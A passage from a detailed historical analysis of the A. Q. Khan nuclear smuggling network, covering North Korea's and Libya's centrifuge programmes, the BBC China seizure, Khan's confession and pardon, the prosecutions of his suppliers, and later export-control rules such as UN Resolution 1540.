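The programme has since grown considerably. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes a second plant at Yongbyon, a two-storey building with room for up to 28 cascades. The IAEA identified it by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong-un in June 2026 with satellite images from its construction. An annex to another plant, at Kangson near the capital, apparently started operating in January. In autumn 2026 North Korea was extending the original Yongbyon plant again, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). A South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North had four enrichment plants and ran them every day.

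### Why North Korea did better

Most accounts treat North Korea as the faster learner, but the dates alone do not quite show this. If the clock starts with the first reported contacts, in the 1980s, both countries took about twenty years or more to reach a plant with thousands of centrifuges. If it starts with the larger deliveries of the 1990s, both took somewhere around 12 years. (North Korea may have been quicker than that, since its plant could have been running for some time before anybody saw it.)

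Iran and North Korea built different types of centrifuge. Iran's 2,952 P-1s in 2007 would have produced at most about 3,000 SWU a year at Holdren's rate. North Korea reported nearly three times that capacity from fewer machines. Iran had had designs for the type North Korea used since 1996, but was still only testing it.

Part of the explanation is that North Korea was a better customer. It had missiles that KRL wanted, and Khan had to keep it satisfied to get more. Pollack says it received preferential treatment. Iran had only money to offer, and when it complained about bad parts, it got more drawings. North Koreans also visited KRL until at least 2001. It is not known what they saw there, but people who can walk around a working centrifuge plant and talk to its staff may learn practical details such as the use of gloves.

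North Korea also had more to build on. By the 1990s it had produced plutonium, which takes competent chemists, engineers and managers, and a government willing to put scarce resources into a bomb for decades. Khan excused himself by reasoning that selling enrichment technology to a country that already had plutonium weapons did no harm. If his story about the 1980s is true, North Korea failed with his goods the first time. It later succeeded with the same supplier, so the goods, its contact with KRL or its own abilities must have changed, and probably all three did.

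Iran's slow progress seems to have been due more to its choices than to a lack of ability. It kept its team tiny for years and later stopped work for diplomatic reasons, and North Korea is not known to have done either. Once Iran put people and money into centrifuges, it went from successful tests to nearly 3,000 working machines in less than ten years, including the suspension.

### The offer to Iraq

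Khan, or somebody using his name, also tried to sell to Iraq. An Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after the invasion of Kuwait, describes a meeting with a middleman who said he represented Khan. According to Albright and Hinderstein, he offered bomb designs and help with enriching uranium and making the weapon. A company Khan owned in Dubai would obtain any materials from Western Europe. The middleman said Khan could not come himself because of the international situation, but a meeting in Greece might be possible.

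Pollack gives the price as $150 million and the delivery time as about three years. That timetable was very optimistic for a country under an embargo and about to go to war, and KRL had taken longer with Khan in charge.

Iraq's bomb scientists suspected a sting and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that they never received one. Laufer writes that Iraq is thought to have turned the offer down, but Albright and Hinderstein point out that the Gulf War began three months later, so the two sides may have run out of time. UN inspectors found the papers in 1995 at a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Pakistan and Khan denied everything, and the IAEA never settled whether the offer was genuine. It resembles what the network offered Iran and later sold to Libya, including the involvement of a company in Dubai.

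### Was there a fourth customer?

After the network collapsed, IAEA investigators found records of centrifuge parts that they could not match to anything they had recovered. Olli Heinonen, who led the investigation, told Pollack that members of the network had talked about "the fourth customer" and that he still did not know whom they meant. Khan's travels suggested Syria, Egypt, Sudan, Saudi Arabia or Kuwait. A large building in north-eastern Syria that resembled the plans for Libya's centrifuge plant turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

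Pollack's own candidate is India, the country Khan had built Pakistan's plant to match. India advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts, and the documents it gave suppliers describe a machine almost identical to the German G-2, the basis of Pakistan's P-2. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa who supplied KRL, also sold equipment to India's programme from the late 1980s. Khan later gave his interrogators two contradictory explanations of how India might have obtained Pakistani technology, which Pollack takes as a sign of guilt.

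The argument that India got the design from somebody in the network is fairly strong, but the evidence that Khan sold it is weak. Wisser seems to have had centrifuge designs of his own to sell, since he offered some to South Africa, and Khan said that Farooq had copies of the drawings. Either of them could have supplied India without telling Khan. Khan's contradictory explanations may have been guesses, given because his interrogators wanted an answer.

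A sale to India would not explain the missing parts very well either. They came from the production line that Tahir set up for Libya after 1997, when India was already buying components on the open market. Heinonen thought somebody might have destroyed, dumped or kept them. No one has identified a fourth buyer.

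## 1984–2003: Libya's order and the exposure of the network

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. It ordered a complete plant, gas to run it and a bomb design, whereas Iran and North Korea bought designs, parts and sample machines and had to build their own plants. Libya's case therefore comes closest to showing how much of a weapons programme a state can buy.

Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in 1969, first tried to buy a nuclear bomb. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how Libya came to disarm, his representatives asked China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and all three refused. Libya also gave Pakistan's nuclear programme somewhere between $100 million and $500 million in the 1970s in exchange for "full access", but seems to have received only some training.

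Libya then hired an expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. He and Libyan technicians worked from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Zippe had built one in Virginia in less than a year. He certainly had better colleagues, and he may also have been more capable than Libya's expert, whose ability is not publicly known.

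### Three rounds with Khan

Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). He told a senior Libyan official what a centrifuge programme would require. The official thought, correctly, that Libya had neither the people nor the industry for it, and Libya declined. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libya asked for the technology and Khan refused for the same reason. The IAEA's version is probably more accurate, since it came from the Libyans.

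Talks resumed in late 1989. In January 1991 Libya received some P-1 documents and components, but no complete machines, and its officials felt they had overpaid. A committee of scientists began to evaluate the drawings the next month. In 1992 the UN imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of it later went to Iran.

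Libya at first concealed these contacts from inspectors and said its dealings with the network began in 1995. It changed its account only after members of the network contradicted it in 2007. In *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Crail saw no sign that Libya had been trying to keep a weapons capability.

In 1995 Libya came back to Khan, this time wanting the P-2. The first machines it got, in 1997, were 20 complete P-1s, along with most of the parts for another 200. The parts did not include rotors or magnets, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004). At 1 SWU a year each, 20 P-1s would take about 250 years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so they were useful only for practice.

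### An order for 10,000 machines

Two sample P-2s arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000, with the necessary pipework, motors and gas-handling equipment. The price was $100 million to $200 million, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, and the network was supposed to finish the plant by June 2003.

Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, more than Pakistan had in 1998. At 5 SWU each, they would deliver 50,000 SWU a year. By Holdren's figures, that would produce about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for ten bombs, which matches the estimate in Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. If Libya's cascades had been as wasteful as Pakistan's, the plant would have made enough for five to seven bombs a year.

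To make ten bombs a year, the plant would also have needed about 85 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas annually, containing about 57 tonnes of natural uranium. Libya discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas from the network and received about two. Two tonnes contain less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, even if a plant could extract all of it, and Holdren's bomb needs 25 kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235. NTI's description of the delivery as enough for a single weapon therefore looks wrong.

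Libya had uranium ore concentrate containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough to supply the full plant for more than 25 years. But it could not turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride gas. It had bought a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the modules, which began to arrive in 1986, came without assembly instructions and stayed in storage until 1998. The equipment for the last step, making the hexafluoride, never came. Even with that equipment, the plant could have fed little more than a third of the centrifuges Libya had ordered.

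In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also delivered documents on how to design and build a bomb. They apparently described the Chinese warhead whose design Pakistan had received in the early 1980s. They included handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Albright and Hinderstein think people working for Khan took these notes, because the notes contain rude remarks about his rival Munir Khan. Unlike the note-takers, Libya had no chance to question the lecturers.

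In *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, Albright (2008) calls the set of blueprints and manuals nearly complete. American officials told The Washington Times (2008) that anyone who tried to detonate a device based on the design would probably have caused a serious accident. Libya told inspectors that it had never assessed the documents. The IAEA found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but Libya also said that it had nobody competent to evaluate them, which seems believable.

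### Who did what

Most of what is public about the division of labour comes from B.S.A. Tahir, the Dubai businessman who organised the Libyan deal. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published Tahir's account, which needs some caution because Tahir had good reason to play down his own part, and the police were defending a Malaysian factory whose parent company was partly owned by the prime minister's son, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

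Tahir had got to know Khan by selling air conditioners to KRL. Tahir described a loose network with no fixed hierarchy, made up largely of people who had supplied Pakistan since the 1980s. The IAEA traced Libya's enrichment equipment to entities in 13 countries but traced the centrifuge know-how to a single source.

| Role | Who filled it | What the job required |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, sample machines and credibility | Khan, with KRL behind him | Long experience with centrifuges |
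| Orders, payments and shipping | Tahir | Trade |
| Sourcing parts, materials and machine tools | Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his son Marco | Trade, with enough engineering to judge the goods |
| Supervising production in Malaysia | Urs Tinner, another son | Good workshop skills and the drawings |
| Planning and equipping a workshop in Libya | Peter Griffin, a British supplier | Knowledge of machine tools, and trade |
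| Gas-handling equipment | Johan Meyer's company Tradefin in South Africa | Process engineering |
| Motors and power supplies | Workshops in Turkey | Electrical engineering |
| Simple metal parts | SCOPE in Malaysia | Ordinary precision machining |

The Malaysian factory shows how little some of the manufacturers needed to know. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for cars and the oil industry. Tahir placed an order worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time, and said the parts were for oil and gas. Urs Tinner joined as a consultant in April 2002 and set up the machines. He took back each drawing when the staff had finished the part, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. In October 2003 he left, taking the hard disk and his personnel file.

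The staff thought he was protecting trade secrets. Malaysian nuclear experts who later studied photographs of the parts could not be certain what they were for either. SCOPE made 14 types of component. A centrifuge has roughly a hundred parts, so a complete order for 10,000 machines meant about a million parts.

SCOPE's parts were all stationary. Tradefin made the elaborate gas-handling equipment but tried and failed to make rotors for the P-2. No rotating parts for the 10,000 machines reached Libya.

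The network may have left the problem for Libya to solve. Libya had also ordered a workshop, known as Project 1001, to make spare parts and additional centrifuges. According to Tahir, Griffin drew up the plans, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to operate the machines. (Griffin's son has denied that either of them did anything illegal.) Albright and Hinderstein suggest that if the network could not make a component, the workshop might have had to, which would have left the project's hardest manufacturing job to its least experienced people.

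Libya could also do little to supervise so many middlemen, because it could not judge the goods they supplied. Gotthard Lerch, the former Leybold-Heraeus employee, allegedly tried to get pipes for the workshop from South Africa and failed, although Libya had already paid.

### Why Libya enriched nothing

Libya told inspectors that its first successful test of a single P-1 was in October 2000, three years after the complete machines arrived. It reported two more successful tests, at high speed, between May and December 2002. Inspectors also found the remains of crashed rotors. In late 2000 Libya began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, 92 in all, although it had received only 20 complete centrifuges. Some shipments contained tubes for P-1 rotors, according to the IAEA's August 2004 report on Libya, but Libya would still have had to make them into working rotors.

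In April 2002, Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. According to the IAEA, none of the cascades was complete by then, but NTI says the smallest one was. Libya said it had never put uranium into any of them. The traces of enriched uranium that inspectors found had come with the equipment from abroad.

The P-2 parts started to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. When inspectors saw them in January 2004, they were still in unopened boxes.

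Libya's most obvious shortage was trained staff. Around the end of the 1970s, an IAEA mission had found generous funding, idle equipment and a "severe shortage of trained personnel" in its civilian nuclear programme. The network offered training in subjects such as welding, gas handling and quality control at sites in Africa, Asia and Europe. North Korean staff could visit KRL, but Libya said that nobody gave its engineers any practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges.

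The programme was also poorly managed. Gaddafi put Matuq M. Matuq, a loyal insider who was not a scientist, in charge of it and kept reorganising the agencies responsible. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials before Gaddafi fell, blames how he ruled the country more generally. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her work, describes how he dismantled state institutions in pursuit of a "stateless state". She argues in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that dictators of weak states lack the institutions to manage a weapons programme, even with a lot of foreign help, and that Libya "never even got close".

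Experts disagree about whether the programme was hopeless. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libya's leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a bomb, and some experts later concluded they had underestimated it. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years and then produced significant amounts of HEU, partly because the network had promised continued technical help.

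Four or five years seems too optimistic. Iran took twenty years to get 3,000 simpler machines running, and it had better engineers and industry. The network had not yet shown that it could make a P-2 rotor outside Pakistan, and Libya had no source of gas for a plant of that size. A team of experienced KRL staff living in Libya might have sped up the work, but there is no sign that Khan had such a team to send. Libya's leaders had nobody who could tell them how the work was going, so their beliefs are good evidence of what they intended but not of how much progress they had made.

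### How the CIA and MI6 got inside

The CIA pursued the network throughout George Tenet's time as director, from 1997 to 2004. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and it identified Libya as a customer around the beginning of 2002. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) gives the fullest account of the operation. Tobey served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff and relies heavily on Tenet's memoirs, so the account is rather flattering.

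Some of the information came from the Tinners. Albright writes that the CIA pressured the family into working for it, most likely in 2003, although by some reports Urs had begun helping several years earlier. They told the CIA about the network and handed over centrifuge components that had not yet gone to Libya. They apparently did not mention the bomb designs on their computers.

Tenet said the CIA had to choose between acting on the first evidence and waiting until it could remove the network "root and branch". By waiting, the agency learned much more about the network's front companies, factories and finances. But Libya received the bomb documents during this period, and copies of them would not be as easy to recover as the equipment. It is unclear whether the CIA knew about that delivery at the time.

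In September 2003 Bush asked Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to meet Tenet in New York the next morning. Tenet showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and said that Khan had sold them. "We know this because we stole them from him," Tenet told him. Musharraf later called it one of his most embarrassing moments as president.

### The BBC China

By then the CIA and MI6 knew that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. With the agreement of Germany and Italy, they had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it on 3 or 4 October 2003. They removed five containers whose papers described the contents as used machine parts.

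The inventory published by the Inspector General of Police adds up to 25,442 aluminium parts, all in boxes with SCOPE's logo. They included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered. The search missed parts from Turkey that were on the same ship and went on to Libya. It also missed another container of P-2 components, which turned up there in March 2004 and which Libya itself reported to the IAEA.

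Bush administration officials credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping such cargoes. Tenet said the initiative had almost nothing to do with the seizure. Tobey thinks the ship would have been stopped anyway, but that the initiative made it easier to get German and Italian help. The information about the ship mattered more, since customs officers could not have recognised the parts by sight.

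### Libya gives up the programme

Libya was already negotiating when the ship reached Taranto. In March 2003, around the start of the Iraq war, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the Libyan intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, had told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met the Libyans in April, May and August, and Gaddafi in September. Gaddafi said he wanted to "clean the file", but he would not agree to inspections.

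On 7 October a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. That is possible, since few Libyans knew about the talks. The Libyans now agreed to let American and British experts in, but gave incomplete answers during the first visit later that month. In November, at a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes and his colleague shared a recording of Khan. During a second visit in December the Libyans admitted to the nuclear weapons programme and showed the experts the bomb documents.

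After more argument over the wording, Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December 2003. In January 2004 American aircraft carried the bomb documents and the first of the centrifuge equipment to the United States. The equipment went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where Union Carbide had built its cascade from Zippe's design four decades earlier. In March a ship collected the heavier items, including 38 tons of high-strength steel.

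American politicians liked to credit the Iraq war for Gaddafi's decision to give up his nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney pointed out that Gaddafi's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. *They Will Laugh at Us*, however, says that Gaddafi had been ready to disarm before the capture, and that seeing it on television made him hesitate. It says he had feared for years that the Americans would overthrow him even if he disarmed, and that he agreed only when they and the British convinced him otherwise. Sanctions had also badly damaged Libya's oil industry.

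Libya had opened talks seven months before the ship was seized, so the seizure cannot explain why the talks began, but it does explain why Libya stopped trying to settle the matter without allowing inspections. The programme's poor progress probably also made it easier for Gaddafi to give it up, because he had many boxes of equipment but no enriched uranium.

### The designs on disk

Libya at first gave inspectors one drawing of each type of centrifuge and a few other documents. Later it handed over a hard drive and two compact disks. One disk held a full set of P-1 drawings with manuals for assembly and testing, and the other held similar material for the P-2. The hard drive contained a promotional film about a nuclear laboratory in the country that had supplied the machines. In August 2004 the IAEA reported that the drawings resembled early European designs and shared features with the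 P-1 and P-2 designs seen in Iran.

Four years later, the IAEA warned at the end of its main report on Libya that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". This included information on bomb design as well as centrifuges. Libya said that its own bomb documents had come only on paper. Members of the network had material on making weapon components that was more up to date than one of the documents found in Iran.

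The most worrying files belonged to the Tinners. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of their files, mostly encrypted, and found designs for smaller and more sophisticated warheads than the one Libya had plans for. The Swiss government later destroyed the files. A senior IAEA official told Albright that he doubted the Tinners had the only copies. According to Albright, Pakistani officials were shocked because they realised the designs must have come from their own arsenal.

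In 1975 Khan needed weeks of access to secret papers, a photocopier and a diplomatic bag to get copies to Pakistan. By 2003 anyone with the right disk could copy a whole collection of designs in minutes, without understanding them or removing the originals. Investigators could count Libya's centrifuges and ship them to Tennessee, but they had no comparable way to count the copies of a file. Albright and Hinderstein feared that the surviving copies might form the core of another network.

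Electronic copies did not make the centrifuges any easier to build. Libya had drawings and manuals for both types of centrifuge but enriched no uranium. Iran and North Korea could have made far more use of the Tinners' warhead designs, because they already had missiles and engineers and were struggling to make a warhead small enough to fit on them.

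## After 2003: who was held responsible, and which rules changed

By the end of 2003 Iran had named Pakistan as the source of its centrifuges, and Libya had shown American and British experts what it had bought. Pakistani intelligence was arresting senior KRL staff, but Musharraf was slow to act against Khan, who was a national hero. According to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a Norwegian defence research report, Musharraf did so only after Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, phoned to warn him that Washington was "going public with this in a few weeks".

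### The confession and the pardon

On 4 February 2004 Khan read a statement in English on Pakistani television, transcribed in *AQ Khan's Televised Appology* (Khan, 2004). He admitted that much of the evidence against him was true, said that his subordinates had acted on his instructions, and denied that the government had ever authorised any of this. He did not say what he had sold, to whom or for how much.

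Musharraf pardoned Khan the next day and called him "my hero and the nation's hero". Newsline (2004), a Pakistani magazine, pointed out that the pardon also spared Musharraf a trial that could have hurt him politically. Musharraf refused an independent inquiry into the army's role and said Pakistan would hand over no documents, as China Daily (2004) reported. The White House, which needed Pakistan's help against terrorism, said it valued his assurances.

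Khan remained under house arrest after the pardon. Neither the IAEA nor the Americans ever got to question him in person. The agency had to send written questions to the Pakistani authorities, who sent back what they said were his answers. In 2006 Pakistan declared the case closed. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006), by an Indian analyst, called this a "hasty burial".

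Khan began to take back his confession in May 2008, when Musharraf was losing power. According to Pollack, Khan later claimed that the military agency in charge of nuclear security had written the confession, and that he had refused to read it until the agency added the words "in good faith". In an AFP interview quoted by SpaceWar, Khan said he had saved Pakistan twice, first by making it a nuclear power and then by taking the blame.

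Khan never stood trial for the sales. A court ended his house arrest in February 2009, but guards still went everywhere with him, according to The Jakarta Post's *Father of Pakistan's bomb AQ Khan dies at 85* (2021). The government confined him again in January 2010, after the *Washington Post* published stories based on his private papers. He died in Islamabad on 10 October 2021, about six weeks after going into hospital with COVID-19, according to DW's *'Father' of Pakistan's atomic bomb dies at 85* (2021).

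### Who authorised the sales?

Pakistan's government has always maintained that Khan acted alone, for money. Pakistani investigators found that he had several expensive houses and $8 million in bank accounts. He reportedly told his interrogators that he wanted to help other Muslim countries defend themselves (Lin, *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*), but that would not explain why he helped North Korea.

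In his private papers, Khan blamed the generals and politicians above him. In *Parsing the Hype* (2010), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's summary of a public discussion, David Albright argues that the North Korean transfers had some support from above, but that the Libyan ones and most of the Iranian ones did not. Two years later he was slightly harder on Khan, writing that even with North Korea, Khan had gone further than the government allowed.

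Most of the evidence comes from people who were trying to stay out of trouble. Besides the letter to his wife, Khan wrote a long statement during the investigation, and Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, prepared a report for foreign governments. In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis tests one of Khan's excuses, that North Korea already had 200 kilograms of Soviet plutonium from the mid-1950s. That would have been about two thirds of Soviet production in 1955. Lewis concludes that Khan would say almost anything to avoid responsibility.

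In *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession*, Khan wrote that the army chief, General Aslam Beg, asked him in early 1989 to help Iran. General Imtiaz Ali, defence adviser to the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, then told him to give Iran drawings and parts of two old P-1 centrifuges. The intelligence report, which Fox News published as *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*, also says that Imtiaz approved the transfer. This concession contradicts the official line that nobody had authorised anything, but it did the army little harm because Imtiaz had worked for a civilian government and was dead.

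Albright and Brannan point out in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* that the network first sold to Iran in 1987, so an order given in 1989 cannot explain that sale. Khan did not claim a new order for the P-1 parts that went to Iran in the 1990s. He wrote that he allowed the shipment because Imtiaz had approved the earlier one.

Beg's role is harder to dismiss. Two American officials say he told them in 1990 and 1991 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran, or had agreed to. An aide to Bhutto's successor, Nawaz Sharif, says that Beg proposed a sale to him in 1991. Beg denies the American accounts. But if he was still trying to persuade the government in 1991, it had presumably not yet agreed. Most likely, Beg liked the idea while he was army chief, one adviser approved one delivery, and Khan did the rest of his business with Iran on his own account.

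Khan's statement is most detailed on North Korea. From about 1993, North Korean missile engineers stayed at Kahuta and worked mainly in two machine shops that also made centrifuges, and they became curious about the centrifuges. Khan claims that General Jehangir Karamat, who became army chief in 1996, accepted $3 million in cash for secret army funds and approved the transfer of 20 outdated P-1 centrifuges and later four P-2s. The North Koreans flew them home in their own plane.

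Karamat denies this. A 1998 letter, apparently signed by a senior North Korean official, seems to support Khan. The National's *North Korea bribed Pakistani generals for nuclear bomb secrets, says top scientist* reports that the letter mentions $3 million for one Pakistani officer and half a million dollars and some jewellery for another. But the letter came from Khan's side, has no letterhead and does not mention nuclear technology. The sums also differ slightly from Khan's statement, which included the half million in the $3 million. A Pakistani official asked The Independent who would pay a bribe and then confirm it in writing.

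The circumstances are better evidence than the letter. The missile deal was between governments, and the army let the North Koreans live at one of the most closely guarded sites in the country. Two dozen centrifuges could hardly have left on a foreign aircraft without some officer's permission. The intelligence report also omits North Korea, as Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology* notes, and this is the case in which the state would look worst.

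An officer's permission does not necessarily reflect government policy. Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010), also by Pollack, suggests a "coalition of the corrupt", in which officers helped Khan for their own reasons. This explanation fits better than official policy or Khan acting alone if a general pocketed the $3 million, but if the money went into secret army funds, official policy becomes more plausible.

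The case against the Pakistani state is weakest for the sales to Libya. Khan's evidence that he had permission is that Zafar Niazi told him the prime minister had agreed. According to an editor's note in *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, Niazi was the Bhutto family's dentist. Most of the goods came from workshops outside Pakistan. In remarks quoted by Dawn, John Chipman, head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, placed the Libyan sales at the opposite end of the spectrum from state-authorised buying.

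The source of the uranium gas that Libya received is still unresolved. Breivik and Toft write that it came on a direct flight from Pakistan, but American intelligence thought North Korea had supplied it. Khan insisted that nobody could remove two tons of gas from Kahuta without the accounts showing it. If the gas did come from there, he must have had help.

Pakistan could have stopped the Libyan deal even if nobody above Khan approved it. Musharraf said he first heard suspicions about Khan in February 2000 (Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*). That November, KRL had a stand at an arms fair in Karachi, where a reporter from the defence publisher Jane's picked up a catalogue of "nuclear-related products". Staff told visitors that the government had approved everything for export. Musharraf responded by letting Khan's contract run out in March 2001 and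 offering him the title of adviser. Libya received its bomb documents the following winter and most of its P-2 parts after that.

In an interview with The Washington Times (2010), Musharraf said that the buying network behind the sales had belonged to "the Pakistan government and our intelligence", not to Khan, though he denied knowing about any sales. The state had built a smuggling operation, exempted its cargo from customs inspection and let Khan run it for 25 years. Albright's view best fits the evidence on official orders, but this negligence probably helped Khan's business more than any order.

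### The sentences

By Breivik and Toft's count, about fifteen people in eight countries had been charged by early 2007. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* and Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* report the main later outcomes.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, already served before the trial |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, already served before the trial |
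| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
| Rainer Vollmerich, who shipped goods to Pakistan | Germany | Just over seven years |
| Gerhard Wisser and his employee Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years, reduced in practice to five years, mostly of house arrest |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Charges dropped, possibly in return for evidence |
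| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No charge, but four years' detention under a security law |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Four months and a fine in 2005; he appealed |

(Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner 2.4 years, probably a slip for 3.4, which is 41 months.)

The Tinners pleaded guilty in September 2012 and admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003. That month they signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz, who attended the hearing, report that the judges found the sentences too light, at about a fifth of the maximum. The judges were not much impressed by the family's work for the CIA, which they thought was done out of fear and for money. They also had evidence that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, most of it from Tahir. But the judges accepted the deal because a full trial might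 have collapsed.

One reason it might have collapsed was that the Swiss government had destroyed most of the evidence. In November 2007 the cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of some 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives, including the warhead designs. The Swiss president announced this six months later, saying it was done to keep the files from terrorists. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* doubted this, arguing that a country able to protect numbered bank accounts could also protect the files. He suspected the real purpose was to hide the family's work for Western intelligence. Albright and Rietz blame American pressure and Swiss reluctance to give the files to Washington.

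Copies of the destroyed files later turned up, including some in the Swiss federal prosecutors' own archives, and the prosecutors used them to rebuild the case. Once the judgments were final, officials destroyed nearly all of these copies too. Because the Swiss had failed to find every copy in their offices, there is little reason to be confident that every copy elsewhere was found. A warhead design in the files had reportedly also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities.

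### Why so few people went to prison

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had 50 or more key people. In some of the countries Khan used, these people had broken no law. *Nuclear Black Markets* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), testimony to the US Congress by an IISS researcher, adds that most countries do not treat export offences as serious crimes. Many suppliers could also say, often truthfully, that they had not known what the parts were for.

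Prosecutors had trouble with evidence as well. Much of what governments knew came from spies, and little of it could be used in court. The United States gave the Swiss no legal help. German prosecutors asked four countries for help in the Lerch case but had received no reply by early 2007. Lerch's first trial had meanwhile failed because of procedural mistakes.

Pakistan questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees and prosecuted none of them. Khan, who knew the most, was never tried. A trial would have let him repeat under oath what he had written about the generals, and the United States wanted Musharraf's cooperation more than it wanted Khan in court.

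Albright and Rietz seem optimistic in thinking that the Tinner case sent a strong message of deterrence. The sons spent years in custody, but their father, whom the judges considered the ringleader, spent only five months there. Anyone considering a similar offer would also notice how many of the Tinners' partners were never tried.

### Resolution 1540 and the search of ships

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the rules bind every state, as Chatham House explains. That includes Pakistan, which has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* prohibits states from helping "non-state actors" get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to keep track of sensitive items, guard them, and control their export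 and passage through ports.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority, so the argument over who authorised Khan also has legal consequences. If he sold to Libya on his own, he is the kind of person the drafters had in mind. If the army chief approved the North Korean deal, Pakistan could argue that Khan was not a non-state actor, although it would still have a duty to control exports.

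The resolution would not have stopped Khan from getting the designs in 1974, because the Netherlands already had secrecy rules and FDO broke them. In 1976, the resolution might have given the Dutch government the law it lacked to stop the export of the steel tubes. It would have been most useful in 1997, because Khan chose Dubai and later Malaysia partly for their weak controls, though a customs officer would still have had to recognise the parts.

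The Proliferation Security Initiative was a few months old when the BBC China was stopped. It has since grown from 11 countries to more than 100. Members promise to stop and search suspicious cargo where their laws allow it, but the initiative has no treaty or permanent organisation. Fitzpatrick worried that this informality would weaken it over time. He also wanted governments to ratify a 2005 change to maritime law that lets them board one another's ships on the high seas.

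Searching ships would not have stopped Khan in 1974, because his photocopies travelled by diplomatic bag. From 1997 it could have stopped many more of Libya's crates, if someone had known which ships to search. It could not have stopped the North Koreans' plane or a design sent as a computer file.

### Pakistan's law and the control of know-how

Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004. It covers nuclear technology as well as goods, applies to Pakistanis abroad and allows prison sentences of up to 14 years. An export law would have been irrelevant in 1974, when Khan was bringing secrets into Pakistan. In 1997 the act would have made his private sales a clear crime, but the people who should have enforced it were not inspecting KRL's cargo. It might have deterred his subordinates more than Khan himself.

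Lawyers call the transfer of know-how without goods "intangible technology transfer". It includes teaching a course, emailing a drawing or advising a foreign customer. European Union controls cover software and technology as well as equipment, according to Bromley and Maletta. Some countries also control transfers between people of different citizenship (WorldECR, 2023), so an employer may need a licence before showing a design to a foreign colleague in the same building.

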